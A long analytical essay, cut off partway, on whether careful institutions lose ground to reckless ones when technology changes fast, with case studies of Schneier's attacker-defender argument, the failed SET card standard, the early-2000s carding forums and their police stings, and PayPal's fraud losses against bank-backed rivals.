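# Do cautious institutions lose ground to reckless ones when technology changes fast?

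## The claim and how to test it

When a new technology spreads within a few years and the rules for it are still unsettled, some people and organisations adopt it at once and others wait. Criminals may start using it before the police do. A start-up may offer a service that established companies believe is illegal, and one software firm may release a product while its rivals are still testing theirs. Many writers on security, business and artificial intelligence (AI) hold that careful organisations lose ground in such periods, because careless ones gain money, customers or a technical lead before the careful ones start. If they are right, asking a responsible organisation to hold back leaves the technology to the people who worry least about harm.

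### Schneier's argument

The clearest statement of the claim is a short essay, Bruce Schneier's *How Changing Technology Affects Security* (2012). Schneier, an American cryptographer who writes about security for a general audience, describes security as a balance between attackers and defenders that new technology keeps upsetting. Defenders are everyone whose job is to prevent or undo misuse, such as police, banks' fraud departments, security teams and software maintainers. Both sides can use a new tool, but Schneier gives a three-step argument for why attackers tend to use it first.

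The first step is that an attacker can just start using a tool, while society has to adopt it as a group, which takes agreement, coordination and often a long purchasing process. In Schneier's example, a bank robber at the end of the horse-and-buggy era could drive off in a motorcar, but the town's police had to decide that they needed a car, find the money, choose a model, buy it, write policies and train officers. If only one town did this, the robber could move on to the next.

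The history is a little messier than the example. Guinness World Records' *First recorded use of a getaway car* gives the earliest known case as a church robbery in Santillana del Mar, Spain, on 14 February 1904. "Auto gangs" appeared in Britain and the United States from about 1905, and the police at first could not counter them. Yet the police of Akron, Ohio, had owned a motor vehicle since 1899, an electric wagon with a top speed of 18 miles an hour. They had a car before the first recorded getaway, but presumably not one fast enough to catch robbers. The date on which each side first bought the technology is therefore little evidence of who was ahead.

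Schneier's other example is crime on the early internet. New criminals set up markets for stolen card data, while police forces took most of a decade to catch up because they couldn't dismiss their old-school detectives and hire people who understood the network. Schneier also mentions in passing that newcomers moved online before the Mafia did. The criminologist Sam McQuade similarly writes in *Technology-enabled Crime, Policing and Security* that successful criminals rarely change methods that work for them. The criminal world as a whole seems to adapt more readily than any particular criminal because anyone can enter it, whereas a police force has no such supply of replacements.

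Step two is that an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to guard against every possible attack. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson illustrates this in *Why Information Security is Hard* with a large program that contains a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. A lone attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug a year. Anderson says a government defender with ten million hours of testing a year would find 100,000 bugs, with a 10% chance that they include the attacker's. The stated hours actually give about 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, so there is a tenfold error somewhere, and correcting the results makes the defender's position worse. Anderson does see ways out. A single repair, such as a better compiler (the tool that turns source code into a running program), might remove a whole class of bugs at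 once, or engineers might make the security-critical part small enough to check completely.

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, thinks step two fails once there are many people to attack. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), he notes that two billion internet users would outnumber even two million attackers by a thousand to one, so most users can't each be facing a determined attacker. Criminals who want money must also make a profit on average. An attack is therefore worth running only when E{G} − C > 0, where E{G} is the average gain per attack, counting the failures, and C is the cost.

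Much of a criminal's difficulty is finding victims worth attacking. Suppose one person in 10,000 would yield a profit, and the criminal needs one attack in 20 to pay off. The criminal then has to find some visible trait that is (1/20) ÷ (1/10,000) = 500 times as common among profitable targets as among unprofitable ones. Herley puts the equivalent ratio for mammograms, after decades of medical effort, at about 14.5. This difficulty would help to explain why, as an earlier Microsoft report, *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), observed, most internet users are unharmed each year despite having many gaps in their defences. Herley's reply covers crime for profit, but not a spy or saboteur with one particular target in mind, such as Anderson's imaginary attacker, who wants a list of informers from an army computer.

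Schneier's third step, which he derives from the first two, is that attackers move first. More complicated systems allow more kinds of attack, attackers try the new ones before anyone has prepared for them, and society responds afterwards. For example, airports brought in shoe scanners after a man tried to blow up a plane with a bomb in his shoe. Schneier calls this a first-mover advantage. Economists usually use that term for a lasting benefit from entering a market or using a technique before others. The essay makes a much stronger case that attackers get a head start than that the head start lasts.

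Schneier grants that some technologies are exceptions. Fingerprinting let the police identify suspects who had left the scene and did not help criminals. House alarms, computer authentication and car immobilisers (devices that stop an engine from starting without the right key) also helped only defenders. Two-way radio helped both sides, but it helped police on the street more.

The immobiliser is the exception with the best data. *The engine immobiliser*, a study of the European Union rule that made the device compulsory in new cars, estimates that the rule cut car theft by 40%, even after allowing for thieves who switched to cars without one. Preventing one theft took 34 devices at 50 euros each, or 1,700 euros. Schneier wrote that such technologies benefit the defender "immediately", but this one did not, even though it is useless to criminals. A British Home Office study, which Webster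 summarises on a website about drugs and crime, compared countries that fitted immobilisers at different speeds. The effect was small at first, because thieves turned to older, unprotected cars, and became pronounced only once most cars had the device.

Schneier's view of who will win has changed over time. In *Our Security Models Will Never Work*, Schneier (2013) concedes that society still wins "for the most part", but doubts that it can keep winning as technology lets small groups do more damage. In May 2026, after the AI company Anthropic announced a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, Schneier (2026) predicted in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* that the short term would be more dangerous but that defenders who use AI would have the advantage in the long run. A few weeks later, in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* (2026), Schneier thought it unclear who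 would win. These positions are compatible with the 2012 essay, which is about who starts first.

### Three contests

Schneier wrote about criminals and the police. People now apply the same reasoning to companies, and there the steps don't all carry over.

Criminals and defenders want different things. A card thief only needs to earn more than the theft costs, so the thief and the bank can both do well for years. The ground they can gain or lose is criminal income, or the state's ability to enforce its rules.

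A start-up and a regulated incumbent (an established organisation under rules that new entrants don't yet face, or don't follow) compete for the same customers. The incumbent can often buy the same technology, but it may lack permission to use it, or the willingness to act without permission. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017), the law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry use the title phrase for going into a business whose plan relies to a significant degree on getting the law changed. Their examples include Uber, Airbnb, Tesla and the fantasy-sports site DraftKings. In a summary on Oxford Law Blogs (2017), they describe how such firms operate in legal grey areas, or break the law and ask forgiveness afterwards, and try to grow "too big to ban" before regulators can act. Some also mobilise their users as a political force. Step two of Schneier's argument applies only weakly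 here, because a bank can survive by keeping enough customers, without blocking every possible rival.

Careless and careful firms in the same market face the same law but differ in how much testing or protection they pay for. Anderson explains why carelessness can be rational. Software costs a great deal to write and almost nothing to copy, each user makes it more valuable to the others, and switching to a rival is expensive. Markets with these features tend to end up with one dominant firm, so arriving early matters more than arriving with a sound product. Anderson quotes the attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Unlike the bank robber, however, a firm that ships a product full of flaws has to defend it afterwards, and then step two works against the firm that moved first.

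### Caution, slowness and the cost of rules

In the 2013 essay, Schneier writes that attackers are "not limited by bureaucracy, laws, or ethics". These three limits have different causes and remedies.

Bureaucracy, law and ethics can each make an organisation slow to adopt a technology. A bureaucratic organisation would move sooner if it could, but procurement, coordination, missing skills or cost hold it back. Laws make adoption harder for those who obey them. Ethics is the closest of the three to caution in the strict sense, because a cautious actor delays or limits its use of a technology to reduce harm to itself or others. The three are hard to tell apart from outside. A bank that takes two years to launch a service may have spent them on safety tests, on getting a licence, or on waiting for its own IT department.

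Both of Schneier's main examples are about slowness, not caution. The police department that kept its horses and buggies wasn't worried that a police car might hurt someone, and the detectives who struggled online lacked skills. The examples are good evidence that slow organisations lose ground for a while, but rather weak evidence about cautious ones. The remedy also depends on why an institution is losing ground. If it is slow, it can speed up purchasing without necessarily making anyone less safe. If a newcomer isn't held to the same rules, a regulator can enforce them. If the institution is truly cautious, there may be no remedy without a downside, because shortening a delay can reduce protection, unless the delay never provided any.

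An actor is reckless if it accepts legal risk, or risk to other people, that most of its peers refuse at the time. A firm that does the same checks as everyone else but moves faster is not reckless by this definition, so its victory over a slower rival doesn't show whether recklessness gives an advantage.

### What to ask of each case

A test of the claim has to begin by identifying what slowed the cautious institution. There are usually several causes, and one can often establish only which slowed it most.

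How much ground the careful side lost depends heavily on what one counts. In *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, Schneier admits he has only a "hand-wavy" answer to whether attackers or defenders are winning on the internet. Healey and Jain (2025) tried to improve on this in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* by collecting figures from security companies. In one firm's data, the time organisations take to detect and eject intruders fell from more than 400 days in 2011 to about a dozen. Another firm's data show median losses per incident rising about fifteenfold since 2008. Both can be true, and a writer could pick whichever suits their thesis. So each case needs to specify the kind of ground being measured, whether market share, technical lead, criminal income or the power to enforce rules.

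Another measure is the length of the gap between one side's effective use of a technology and the other side's effective use or response. In McQuade's account, a crime is "new" while investigators don't understand it and the law may not forbid it, "adaptive" as others copy and vary it, and "ordinary" once police recognise it and prosecutors know how to charge it. McQuade measures the lag from the first appearance of a new crime to the development of countermeasures, and takes the passing of a law against it as the signal. A statute is easy to date but can mislead. The United States already had a Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when Robert Morris released the first internet worm in 1988, and prosecutors still found the case difficult. An arrest, a working defence or a fall in losses is better evidence of an effective response.

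It also matters who was ahead at the end, not just early on, and who bore the losses, because a careless institution can look successful while its customers bear them. Anderson illustrates this last point with fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security.

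### Survivors and hindsight

Two errors could bias the answer before anyone looks at the evidence. The first is survivorship bias, which means judging a strategy by the successes people remember. Suppose 100 careful firms each end up worth $1 million, while half of 100 reckless firms fail and are worth nothing, and the other half end up worth $2 million each. The average is $1 million in both groups, so recklessness gained nothing on average. But anyone who looks only at the surviving firms will find the reckless ones worth twice as much as the careful ones.

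People fall for survivorship bias easily. *When Survivorship Bias meets Superstitious Learning*, an essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, describes an experiment in which researchers showed people examples of successful company founders and asked them to bet on whether graduates or dropouts do better. Among those who had seen successful graduates, 87% bet on graduates, compared with 32% of those who had seen successful dropouts. With criminals, the failures can be overrepresented instead, because court files mostly describe people the police caught, and someone who took the money and stopped leaves much less of a trace.

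The other error is to call a firm reckless only after it has failed. If every successful gamble is labelled bold instead, recklessness will never appear to succeed. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, an article on negligence law, distinguishes two biases that contribute to this error. Hindsight bias makes a bad outcome look more predictable than it was. Outcome bias leads people to assume that whoever caused an accident must have been careless.

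Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, measured the effect of hindsight with 76 Stanford undergraduates. The students heard about a city deciding whether to pay for a drawbridge operator in winter as a precaution against floods. One group judged in advance. Two other groups heard that the city had not hired an operator, that a flood had followed, and that the owner of a damaged bakery was suing. All three groups were told to apply a negligence rule used by American courts, which requires a precaution if its burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the loss L. The flood should not have changed the answer, because P is the probability before the event. Yet 24% of the students judging in advance wanted the operator, while 56.9% of those judging afterwards said the city should have hired one, according to Temple Law's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*.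 In one of the two later groups, the judge had warned the students about hindsight and told them to imagine other outcomes, but this made no significant difference.

Warning people to be fair is evidently not enough, so the label "reckless" has to rest on something that existed before the outcome: a licence that other firms waited for, a test that they ran, or a written objection from a regulator or an employee. The weakness of this standard is that it compares a firm with its peers, so if a whole industry drops its precautions together, no firm in it will count as reckless.

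## Card fraud on the early web, 1994 to 2008

Online card fraud is older than the web. In his textbook chapter *Protecting E-Commerce Systems* (2001), Anderson recalls helping the police with a case in 1987. Paying by card online became common only in about 1994 or 1995, when the public went online in large numbers. Many people then began to fear that hackers would intercept millions of card numbers. Visa and MasterCard responded with a payment standard under which a shop would never need to see the customer's card number. The standard failed, and thieves built websites to trade the numbers they stole.

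### How SET hid the card number

The standard was called Secure Electronic Transaction, or SET. The two networks announced a joint plan in June 1995. Talks broke down that September because Visa and Microsoft wanted to pursue their own standard, according to the Los Angeles Times' *MasterCard, Visa Resume Talks on Internet Finance Standard*. Version 1.0 came out on 31 May 1997, and American Banker's *Visa and MasterCard Publish SET Protocol For Internet* records the first purchase made with it, a drill press from Wal-Mart's website.

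SET relied on public-key cryptography. Each party has a public key, which it gives to everyone, and a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the private key will open. The owner can also sign a message with the private key, and anyone can check that signature with the public one. A certificate is a file, signed by a trusted organisation, that confirms whose public key it is. Stallings (2000), in *The SET Standard & E-Commerce*, describes a purchase roughly as follows:

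1. Before shopping, the customer installed "wallet" software and obtained a certificate from the bank that had issued the card. The shop needed software of its own, two certificates (for signing and for exchanging keys) and a copy of the certificate of the payment gateway, the computer that passed payments on to the banks.
2. At checkout, the wallet split the purchase into order information (OI) and payment information (PI), which included the card number. It encrypted PI so that only the gateway could read it.
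3. The wallet then computed a hash of each part, H(OI) and H(PI). A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice nobody can find a second file with the same one. The wallet joined the two hashes, hashed the result and signed it with the customer's private key, which gave the "dual signature" DS = Sign[H(H(PI) ‖ H(OI))].
4. The shop received OI, H(PI) and DS, which was enough to check the signature without seeing the card number. It passed the encrypted payment to the gateway, which used PI, H(OI) and DS to make the same check without learning what the customer had bought.
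5. Once the gateway had approved the payment, the shop confirmed the order and sent the goods.

The dual signature prevented a dishonest shop from attaching a customer's payment to a different order. A stolen card number was also not enough to make a SET purchase. Paulson (2002) explains in *Verifying the SET Protocol* that the thief would have needed the customer's signing key and a secret number issued at registration.

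The standard had exceptions that undid part of this. A bank could authorise a shop to receive card numbers, and a shop could choose to accept a card number alone. Anderson traces the first exception to large merchants who kept customers' card numbers to index their marketing databases. This broke their agreements with the banks, but they weren't prepared to stop.

### Why the weaker method won

The alternative was Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), an encryption system built into ordinary web browsers. When a customer opened a payment page, the shop's server sent its certificate and the browser checked it. The browser then generated a random secret and sent it to the server, encrypted with the shop's public key. Both computers used the secret to derive the keys that encrypted the rest of the session. The customer typed in a card number, which the browser encrypted and the server decrypted, and the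 shop charged the card much as it would for a telephone order. SSL kept eavesdroppers from reading the card number, but the shop still received it and had no proof that the customer owned the card.

The card networks had correctly identified stored card numbers as the thing to protect. Anderson wrote that no case of anyone stealing card numbers from internet traffic had ever been confirmed, whereas thieves often broke into shops' computers. SSL protected a number only in transit, and the number might then sit in a shop's database for years. American Banker's *Set Protocol Gets 2d Look After Wave Of Web Breaches*, from about early 2000, mentions a report that someone had taken more than 485,000 card records from a single site.

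SSL, however, was already in use. Roberts's *On your mark, get SET, wait!* (1998) reports that retailers had completed hundreds of thousands of SSL payments, perhaps millions, without a major breach, while SET was still in pilot tests. Chase Manhattan gave 25 employees wallet software, had them shop at Wal-Mart, and found that products from different suppliers didn't always work together, even when they all complied with SET. A purchase took up to 90 seconds. At another bank, First Union, the call-centre staff knew about accounts but not about modems, so it wasn't clear who would help a customer whose wallet failed.

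The costs also fell on people who had little reason to pay them. American Banker put the price for a merchant at about $20,000. Farrell (2005), in *the limits of crypto and authentication*, remembers talk of cutting merchants' card fees by 26 basis points (0.26% of the sale), which the merchants thought trivial. At that rate, a shop would have needed about $7.7 million in SET sales ($20,000 ÷ 0.0026) to recover its costs from lower fees alone. Farrell thinks SET failed mainly because banks would have had to spend billions on issuing and managing certificates. Farrell ran a SET project at CyberCash, a payment company with a rival protocol, and acknowledges a possible bias, but Anderson also thought that certificates for every cardholder would have been enormously expensive.

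Customers had even less reason to switch, and Anderson thought they "would have been insane to use SET". Under the rules for telephone orders, they could reverse a payment if the goods disappointed them. SET treated a purchase as if the customer had been in the shop, and in many countries that would have taken this right away.

Nobody wanted to go first, either. Wal-Mart's manager for electronic retail told Roberts that customers needed wallets before merchants would offer the option. When American Banker revisited SET in about early 2000, nearly 100 merchants were using it in Finland, but the only seller using it in the United States was the Treasury, for savings bonds. Jarupunphol and Mitchell, in *The Future of SET*, still argued that SET's adoption might be a matter of time, because chip cards could store the keys and spare customers the setup. Paulson wrote in 2002 that SET was hardly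 used.

SSL's success over SET is weak evidence that carelessness beats caution. SET was late mostly because the card networks quarreled, the software was incompatible, and certificates had to be distributed to millions of people. Even if it had arrived earlier, it would have offered customers nothing they wanted. The shops that used SSL weren't reckless either, since nearly all of their peers did the same.

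Simpler precautions had worked well in ordinary shops. Spanish banks made merchants check every card payment with the bank, however small, and according to Anderson their fraud losses fell 26-fold, from 0.21% of turnover in 1988 to 0.008% in 1991. French banks introduced chip cards, a more elaborate technology, and cut losses about tenfold between 1987 and 1995.

### Who paid for the fraud

The banks could do without SET because they had already passed most of the risk to merchants. When shops began taking orders by post and telephone in the 1970s, nobody could inspect the card, so the banks made the merchant liable for disputes. In a chargeback, a cardholder who didn't recognise a payment called the bank that had issued the card, and the merchant lost the full amount plus a handling fee. The process was the same whether the cause was a thief, a faulty product or a lying customer. The merchant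 could also lose any goods already sent.

Jarupunphol and Mitchell note that a sale over SSL counted as "card not present", so the merchant bore the chargeback, while a SET sale counted as if the card had been present, so the bank would have borne the fraud. In about early 2000, for example, American Banker reported that the online travel agency Expedia expected a charge of up to $6 million because it had sold air tickets to people using card numbers stolen elsewhere. Merchants still bear most of these losses. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Sullivan (2016) found in *Chargebacks* that 70 to 80% of American chargebacks ended as the merchant's liability, and that about half of all chargebacks were for fraud.

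The institutions behind the careful standard lost very little ground when it was beaten. Cards remained the normal way to pay online, and the banks kept collecting fees while others covered most of the fraud.

The best surviving figures on how much fraud there was come from an annual survey of online merchants by CyberSource, which The Green Sheet's *The worldwide fraud web exposed* (2010) summarises:

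| Year | Share of online revenue lost to fraud |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 3.6% |
| 2004 | 1.8% |
| 2008 | 1.4% |
| 2009 | 1.2% |

CyberSource was a risk-management firm, so it had an interest in merchants worrying about fraud. A falling fraud rate doesn't obviously serve that interest, although it does suggest that the industry's products work. For the 2009 figure, a research company hired by CyberSource completed 352 interviews with people who handled payment risk at online merchants, according to the trade publication Digital Transactions. The numbers are therefore merchants' own reports of their losses, and some of the fall could be survivorship bias, because shops that fraud had put out of business couldn't answer.

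Even so, the early rate of 3.6% was very high. Anderson puts the cost of fraud on international Visa and MasterCard transactions at about 0.15% before a rise in the late 1990s. The early online rate was 24 times that, although the two figures don't have quite the same base. At 3.6%, a shop with online sales of about $560,000 lost $20,000 a year to fraud, as much as it would have cost to install SET. A medium-sized shop could have justified that price, but almost no customers could have used SET.

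Online sales were growing so fast that a falling fraud rate didn't mean thieves were earning less. Total fraud losses fell in 2009, to $3.3 billion, for the first time since 2003.

Card companies later proposed separate measures that offered some of what SET had promised without requiring every shopper to hold a certificate. Visa announced that from 2001 its merchants would have to install firewalls, keep their software patched and encrypt stored data, which made the card numbers in their databases harder to steal. American Express planned card numbers that worked only once, so that a stolen one would be useless. Visa later promoted 3-D Secure, in which the customer's bank checks their identity during the purchase.

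Progress was still slow in the United States. Sullivan's *The Changing Nature of U.S. Card Payment Fraud* (2010) attributes this to conflicts of interest, weak incentives and a lack of coordination. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City (2025) finds that the fraud rate on American debit cards in card-not-present sales has risen gradually over the past decade.

### The carding forums

Stealing a card number and turning it into money take different skills, so thieves had good reason to trade. The sociologist Jonathan Lusthaus writes in *The Cybercrime Industry* (2025) that profit-driven cybercrime showed early signs in the 1990s but took off around 2000. Online marketplaces for stolen data then began to attract hundreds, and sometimes thousands, of members. People called the trade "carding".

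ShadowCrew had about 4,000 members. The Department of Justice's *Nineteen Individuals Indicted in Internet 'Carding' Conspiracy* (2004) lists its wares as stolen card and bank account numbers and counterfeit driving licences, passports and Social Security cards. DarkMarket sold card data, passwords and equipment for committing fraud, and had over 2,500 members at its peak. Max Butler, a San Francisco hacker known as "Iceman", created CardersMarket. He also broke into the computers of banks and card processors and sold what he found.

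Such a market is hard to run because its customers are thieves who know each other only by nicknames and can't go to court. Lusthaus found in *How Does the Business of Cybercrime Work?* that they solved this problem much as eBay did, with numerical ratings and written reviews of sellers. For large deals, a trusted third party could hold the money until the buyer had checked the goods. A senior member settled disputes, and the loser might be banned. On ShadowCrew, sellers had to pass a review before they could trade, and members tested the products and posted the results.

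These arrangements had a weakness, because a police officer could earn a good reputation too.

The U.S. Secret Service (2004), which investigates financial crime, began Operation Firewall in July 2003 and was intercepting the forums' communications by early 2004. That October it announced 28 arrests in eight American states and six other countries, which put an end to ShadowCrew. The suspects had traded at least 1.7 million card numbers, but banks put their losses at a little over $4.3 million, or about $2.50 per number. This fits Herley's view that a criminal's main difficulty is finding profitable victims. The agency also said it had prevented potentially hundreds of millions of dollars in losses, but that figure is much harder to check.

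The trade soon resumed. Butler's scheme ran from about June 2005 until his arrest on 5 September 2007, according to the Department of Justice's *"Iceman," Founder of Online Credit Card Theft Ring, Indicted on Wire Fraud* (2007). His computers held more than 1.8 million card numbers. In 2010 a court sentenced Butler, by then using the surname Vision, to 13 years in prison and ordered him to pay $27.5 million in restitution, according to the blogger Dissent's *(follow-up) Max Ray Vision sentenced to 13 years, $27.5 million restitution* (2010).

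"Master Splyntr", an administrator of the DarkMarket forum, was an FBI agent named Keith Mularski. Computerwoche's *FBI says Dark Market sting netted 56 arrests* dates the sting from late 2006. Police arrested other leaders over the next two years, and by the time the forum closed in October 2008, most of the leadership was in custody and Mularski was running it. One of the arrested leaders had kidnapped and tortured a man he took for an informant, according to iTnews' *FBI agent discusses big cybercrime bust*. The FBI (2008) counted 56 arrests worldwide.

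### Did the police need a decade?

Schneier named CardersMarket and DarkMarket when he argued that police spent most of a decade catching up. Whether he is right depends on the dates used. The ShadowCrew arrests came nine or ten years after ordinary shoppers arrived on the web in 1994 or 1995. But carding became a real industry only around 2000. Counting from then, those arrests, the first effective response, took about four years, and police took about eight to close all three forums.

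The two forums are poor examples of the delay, though. Police arrested Butler about 27 months after his alleged scheme began, and an FBI agent helped run DarkMarket for its last two years. By then the specialists had largely caught up, at least in their ability to infiltrate such forums.

Schneier's explanation was that cities couldn't replace their old-school detectives. But national agencies led these cases, and the Secret Service already had 15 electronic crimes task forces in 2004. Local forces, including those of Newport Beach and Vancouver, assisted. Schneier may well be right about ordinary city detectives, but these cases are little evidence of how they were coping.

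Having an informant on the inside did not always give the Secret Service control. The agency arrested the hacker Albert Gonzalez in 2003 and took him on as an informant. In August 2008 a grand jury indicted him in what the attorney general called the largest identity theft case yet charged in the country. According to eWeek's *DOJ, Secret Service Move Against International Hacker, ID Theft Ring*, the agency had discovered his involvement while he was still working for it.

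The arrests also probably did little to bring down the fraud rate. In CyberSource's figures, the rate had already halved by 2004, and the ShadowCrew arrests came only in late October of that year. Better screening by merchants is a more likely cause, and merchants had the strongest reason to improve it because the chargebacks came out of their accounts.

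## PayPal against bank-backed payment services, 1999 to 2003

Around 2000, most sellers on the auction website eBay could not accept credit cards. In its share prospectus, PayPal (2002) cited estimates that the United States had 22.6 million small businesses but only 3.1 million merchants that took cards. Auction buyers mostly posted cheques or money orders instead. PayPal, a Californian start-up, offered a faster method from October 1999. The buyer entered the seller's email address and an amount, PayPal charged the buyer's card, and the money appeared in the seller's PayPal account within seconds. The card networks treated PayPal as the merchant, so PayPal became liable for the kind of chargebacks that had troubled early online shops.

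PayPal's main rivals had banks behind them. eBay bought the payments company Billpoint in May 1999, five months before PayPal opened. In March 2000 Wells Fargo, a large West Coast bank, agreed to buy 35% of Billpoint and process its payments, subject to Federal Reserve approval, according to Internet News' *eBay, Wells Fargo Seal Electronic Billing Pact*. The bank also ran Billpoint's fraud controls. One of its executives told American Banker that this had averted "millions of dollars of fraud" (*Billpoint Sees an Opportunity as Rival PayPal Initiates Fees*), but she gave no loss rate to compare with PayPal's.

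Citibank opened its own service, c2it, in the autumn of 2000. Customers could send money from any bank, brokerage or card account in their name, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Citibank Debuts Online Person-to-Person Payment System*. Antony Jenkins, c2it's chief operating officer, argued in American Banker's *PayPal Sees Rival Citi As Potential P-to-P Ally* that Citigroup's experience managing fraud would be hard to replicate outside a bank.

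Billpoint started about half a year after PayPal, and c2it a full year after. It is hard to tell whether caution delayed them. Billpoint's delay looks more like slowness than worry about harm, because eBay owned it before PayPal had a product and spent the time before launch building a platform and arranging the partnership with Wells Fargo.

### The size of the lead

PayPal's *Form 10-K* (2002), its annual report to American regulators, gives payment volumes for each quarter of 2000 and 2001, and the amounts the company set aside for losses. PayPal's *Form 10-Q* (2002) adds the first quarter of 2002.

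| Quarter | Payment volume ($ million) | Booked losses ($ million) | Losses as share of volume | Share of volume paid by card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2000 | 46.3 | not comparable | not comparable | 76.2% |
| Apr–Jun 2000 | 248.8 | 2.6 | 1.04% | 81.0% |
| Jul–Sep 2000 | 422.8 | 5.1 | 1.21% | 74.1% |
| Oct–Dec 2000 | 543.6 | 3.3 | 0.61% | 56.9% |
| Jan–Mar 2001 | 642.7 | 3.1 | 0.48% | 48.8% |
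| Apr–Jun 2001 | 746.9 | 2.4 | 0.33% | 50.5% |
| Jul–Sep 2001 | 924.6 | 4.2 | 0.45% | 53.2% |
| Oct–Dec 2001 | 1,205.8 | 5.1 | 0.42% | 52.3% |
| Jan–Mar 2002 | 1,460.4 | 6.9 | 0.47% | 47.7% |

The first quarter isn't comparable because of a merger. Confinity, the start-up that created PayPal, merged on 30 March 2000 with X.com, an internet bank founded by Elon Musk. The volumes include Confinity's payments from before the merger, but the accounts leave out its losses from that period.

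PayPal estimated that about 71% of eBay auctions accepted its service at the end of 2001, against about 25% for Billpoint. Sellers could accept both. PayPal's estimates came from its own sample of listings, but eBay also put Billpoint's share at nearly a quarter, according to Finextra's *EBay buys Wells Fargo out of Billpoint*. The research firm Gartner found that 27% of online consumers used PayPal, 11% used Billpoint and 1% used c2it.

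Neither Billpoint nor Citibank's c2it recovered. In July 2002, eBay agreed to buy PayPal for about $1.5 billion and phase out Billpoint. For the last quarter of that year, eBay (2003) reported $74.7 million in revenue from PayPal and $5.1 million from Billpoint. Citibank stopped c2it's payments on 9 November 2003, according to Finextra's *Citibank to shut down C2IT person-to-person payments business* (2003). c2it peaked at about 350,000 accounts, while PayPal had 31.1 million.

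### What the fraud cost

The booked losses in the table cover stolen cards, sellers who never deliver, and bank transfers that fail, and include an estimate for chargebacks that haven't arrived yet. On this measure PayPal lost $11.0 million in 2000, or 0.87% of its volume, and $14.8 million in 2001, or 0.42%. The worst period was July to October 2000, when what the company called "a significant fraud episode" led to $5.7 million in chargebacks on stolen cards, about $1.4 million a month.

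Max Levchin, the co-founder in charge of technology, recalled much larger losses. In a talk at Stanford University, recorded in Stanford eCorner's *Coping with Fraud* (2004), he said the company was losing "something like 12 million a month in fraud" in June 2000. Three months at that rate would be $36 million, or about 14% of the quarter's payments. Yet in the same talk he put the highest rate PayPal ever saw at "well above 1%", which suggests a figure much lower than 14%.

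PayPal's booked losses are probably more reliable than the figure of $12 million a month. One month at that rate would have exceeded the losses PayPal booked for the entire year. Late chargebacks can't explain the difference, because most had arrived by the time of the annual report. Chargebacks on payments made in 2000 came to $8.9 million for stolen cards and $5.1 million for disputes with sellers, before any recoveries.

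Levchin may have been remembering the company's total spending. Excluding share-based pay and the write-down of goodwill, PayPal's operating costs from April to June 2000 were $34.7 million, or $11.6 million a month, and $10.9 million a month after subtracting revenue. The "$10 million in monthly fraud losses" in the summary of *PayPal*, a podcast by PayPal investor Sequoia Capital, also fits this explanation. But the explanation remains a guess, because Levchin said explicitly that salaries and bonuses came on top of the fraud.

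Levchin also gives two rates for the end of 2001 in the talk. He first says 0.55%, then, a few sentences later, 0.49% for the middle of the year and 0.37% for the end. The accounts show 0.42% for the last quarter, which is closer to 0.37%. The 0.55% figure would fit the start of 2001 better.

Fraud at $12 million a month would have used up the $100 million X.com raised in March 2000 in little more than eight months. At the corrected rate, fraud cost PayPal less in 2000 than the $14.9 million it paid people to sign up and refer friends. Fraud was still a serious problem for a business with thin margins. PayPal made its first quarterly profit, $1.2 million, in early 2002. If it had still been losing 1.21% of its volume to fraud, its fraud losses that quarter would have been $10.8 million higher, and it would not have made a profit.

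### How the detection systems worked

PayPal was badly unprepared for chargebacks. Levchin recalls that when someone warned the founders they would be overwhelmed by them, he and his co-founder, Peter Thiel, had never heard the word. Because chargebacks take months to arrive, none came for six months, and the founders concluded that people were fundamentally good.

The company then built two programs, IGOR and ILYA. PayPal described IGOR as monitoring "account and transaction relationship patterns" to limit the damage once stolen money was in the system. ILYA used the characteristics of individual accounts and payments to stop such money from entering or leaving. PayPal kept the details secret, and the public descriptions don't specify which patterns counted or how the programs weighed them.

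Money often stayed inside PayPal for a while, which helped the company detect fraud. A shop that receives a stolen card number sees one purchase, but PayPal could follow the money from the card to the first recipient and on to anyone that recipient paid. American Banker reports a case from late 2000 in which a Los Angeles company took orders for PlayStation consoles in October and promised delivery in mid-December. That would have given it about two months to withdraw the money before customers complained. PayPal's investigators noticed the pattern, froze the funds and refunded the buyers, and police arrested the sellers. The account comes from Levchin, but it illustrates why a payment company might catch a fraud before any buyer knew of it.

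PayPal also used simpler controls. To check that a customer owned a bank account, it deposited two random amounts of between 1 and 99 cents and asked the customer what they were. A thief who couldn't see the account had one chance in 9,801 of guessing both. The share of PayPal accounts that had passed this check rose from 1.8% at the end of June 2000 to 21% three months later. Customers who hadn't passed it could initially spend only $250 by card. PayPal also made it harder to open accounts in bulk by having new users complete an early CAPTCHA, a puzzle that is easier for people than for programs.

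Part of the fall in the loss rate came from PayPal steering customers away from cards, mainly because a bank transfer cost it 3 cents and a card payment cost 1.9% plus 15 cents. Chargebacks as a share of card payments alone are therefore a better test of detection. Chargebacks for stolen cards fell from 1.04% of card volume in 2000 to 0.28% in 2001. Some chargebacks for late 2001 were still to come, but even if PayPal's entire $7.2 million reserve had gone on stolen cards, the rate would have been 0.68%. Before those late claims, the rate for disputes with sellers barely changed, from 0.59% to 0.58%. PayPal had apparently become better at detecting stolen cards, but not yet at detecting dishonest or incompetent sellers.

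### Did fraud ruin the rivals?

In Levchin's appealing explanation of what happened next, PayPal and a group of Russian criminals each improved in response to the other. The criminals "got better and better at destroying all of our competitors", who hadn't had the same practice. In this account, PayPal's early losses led it to develop a defence that nobody else had.

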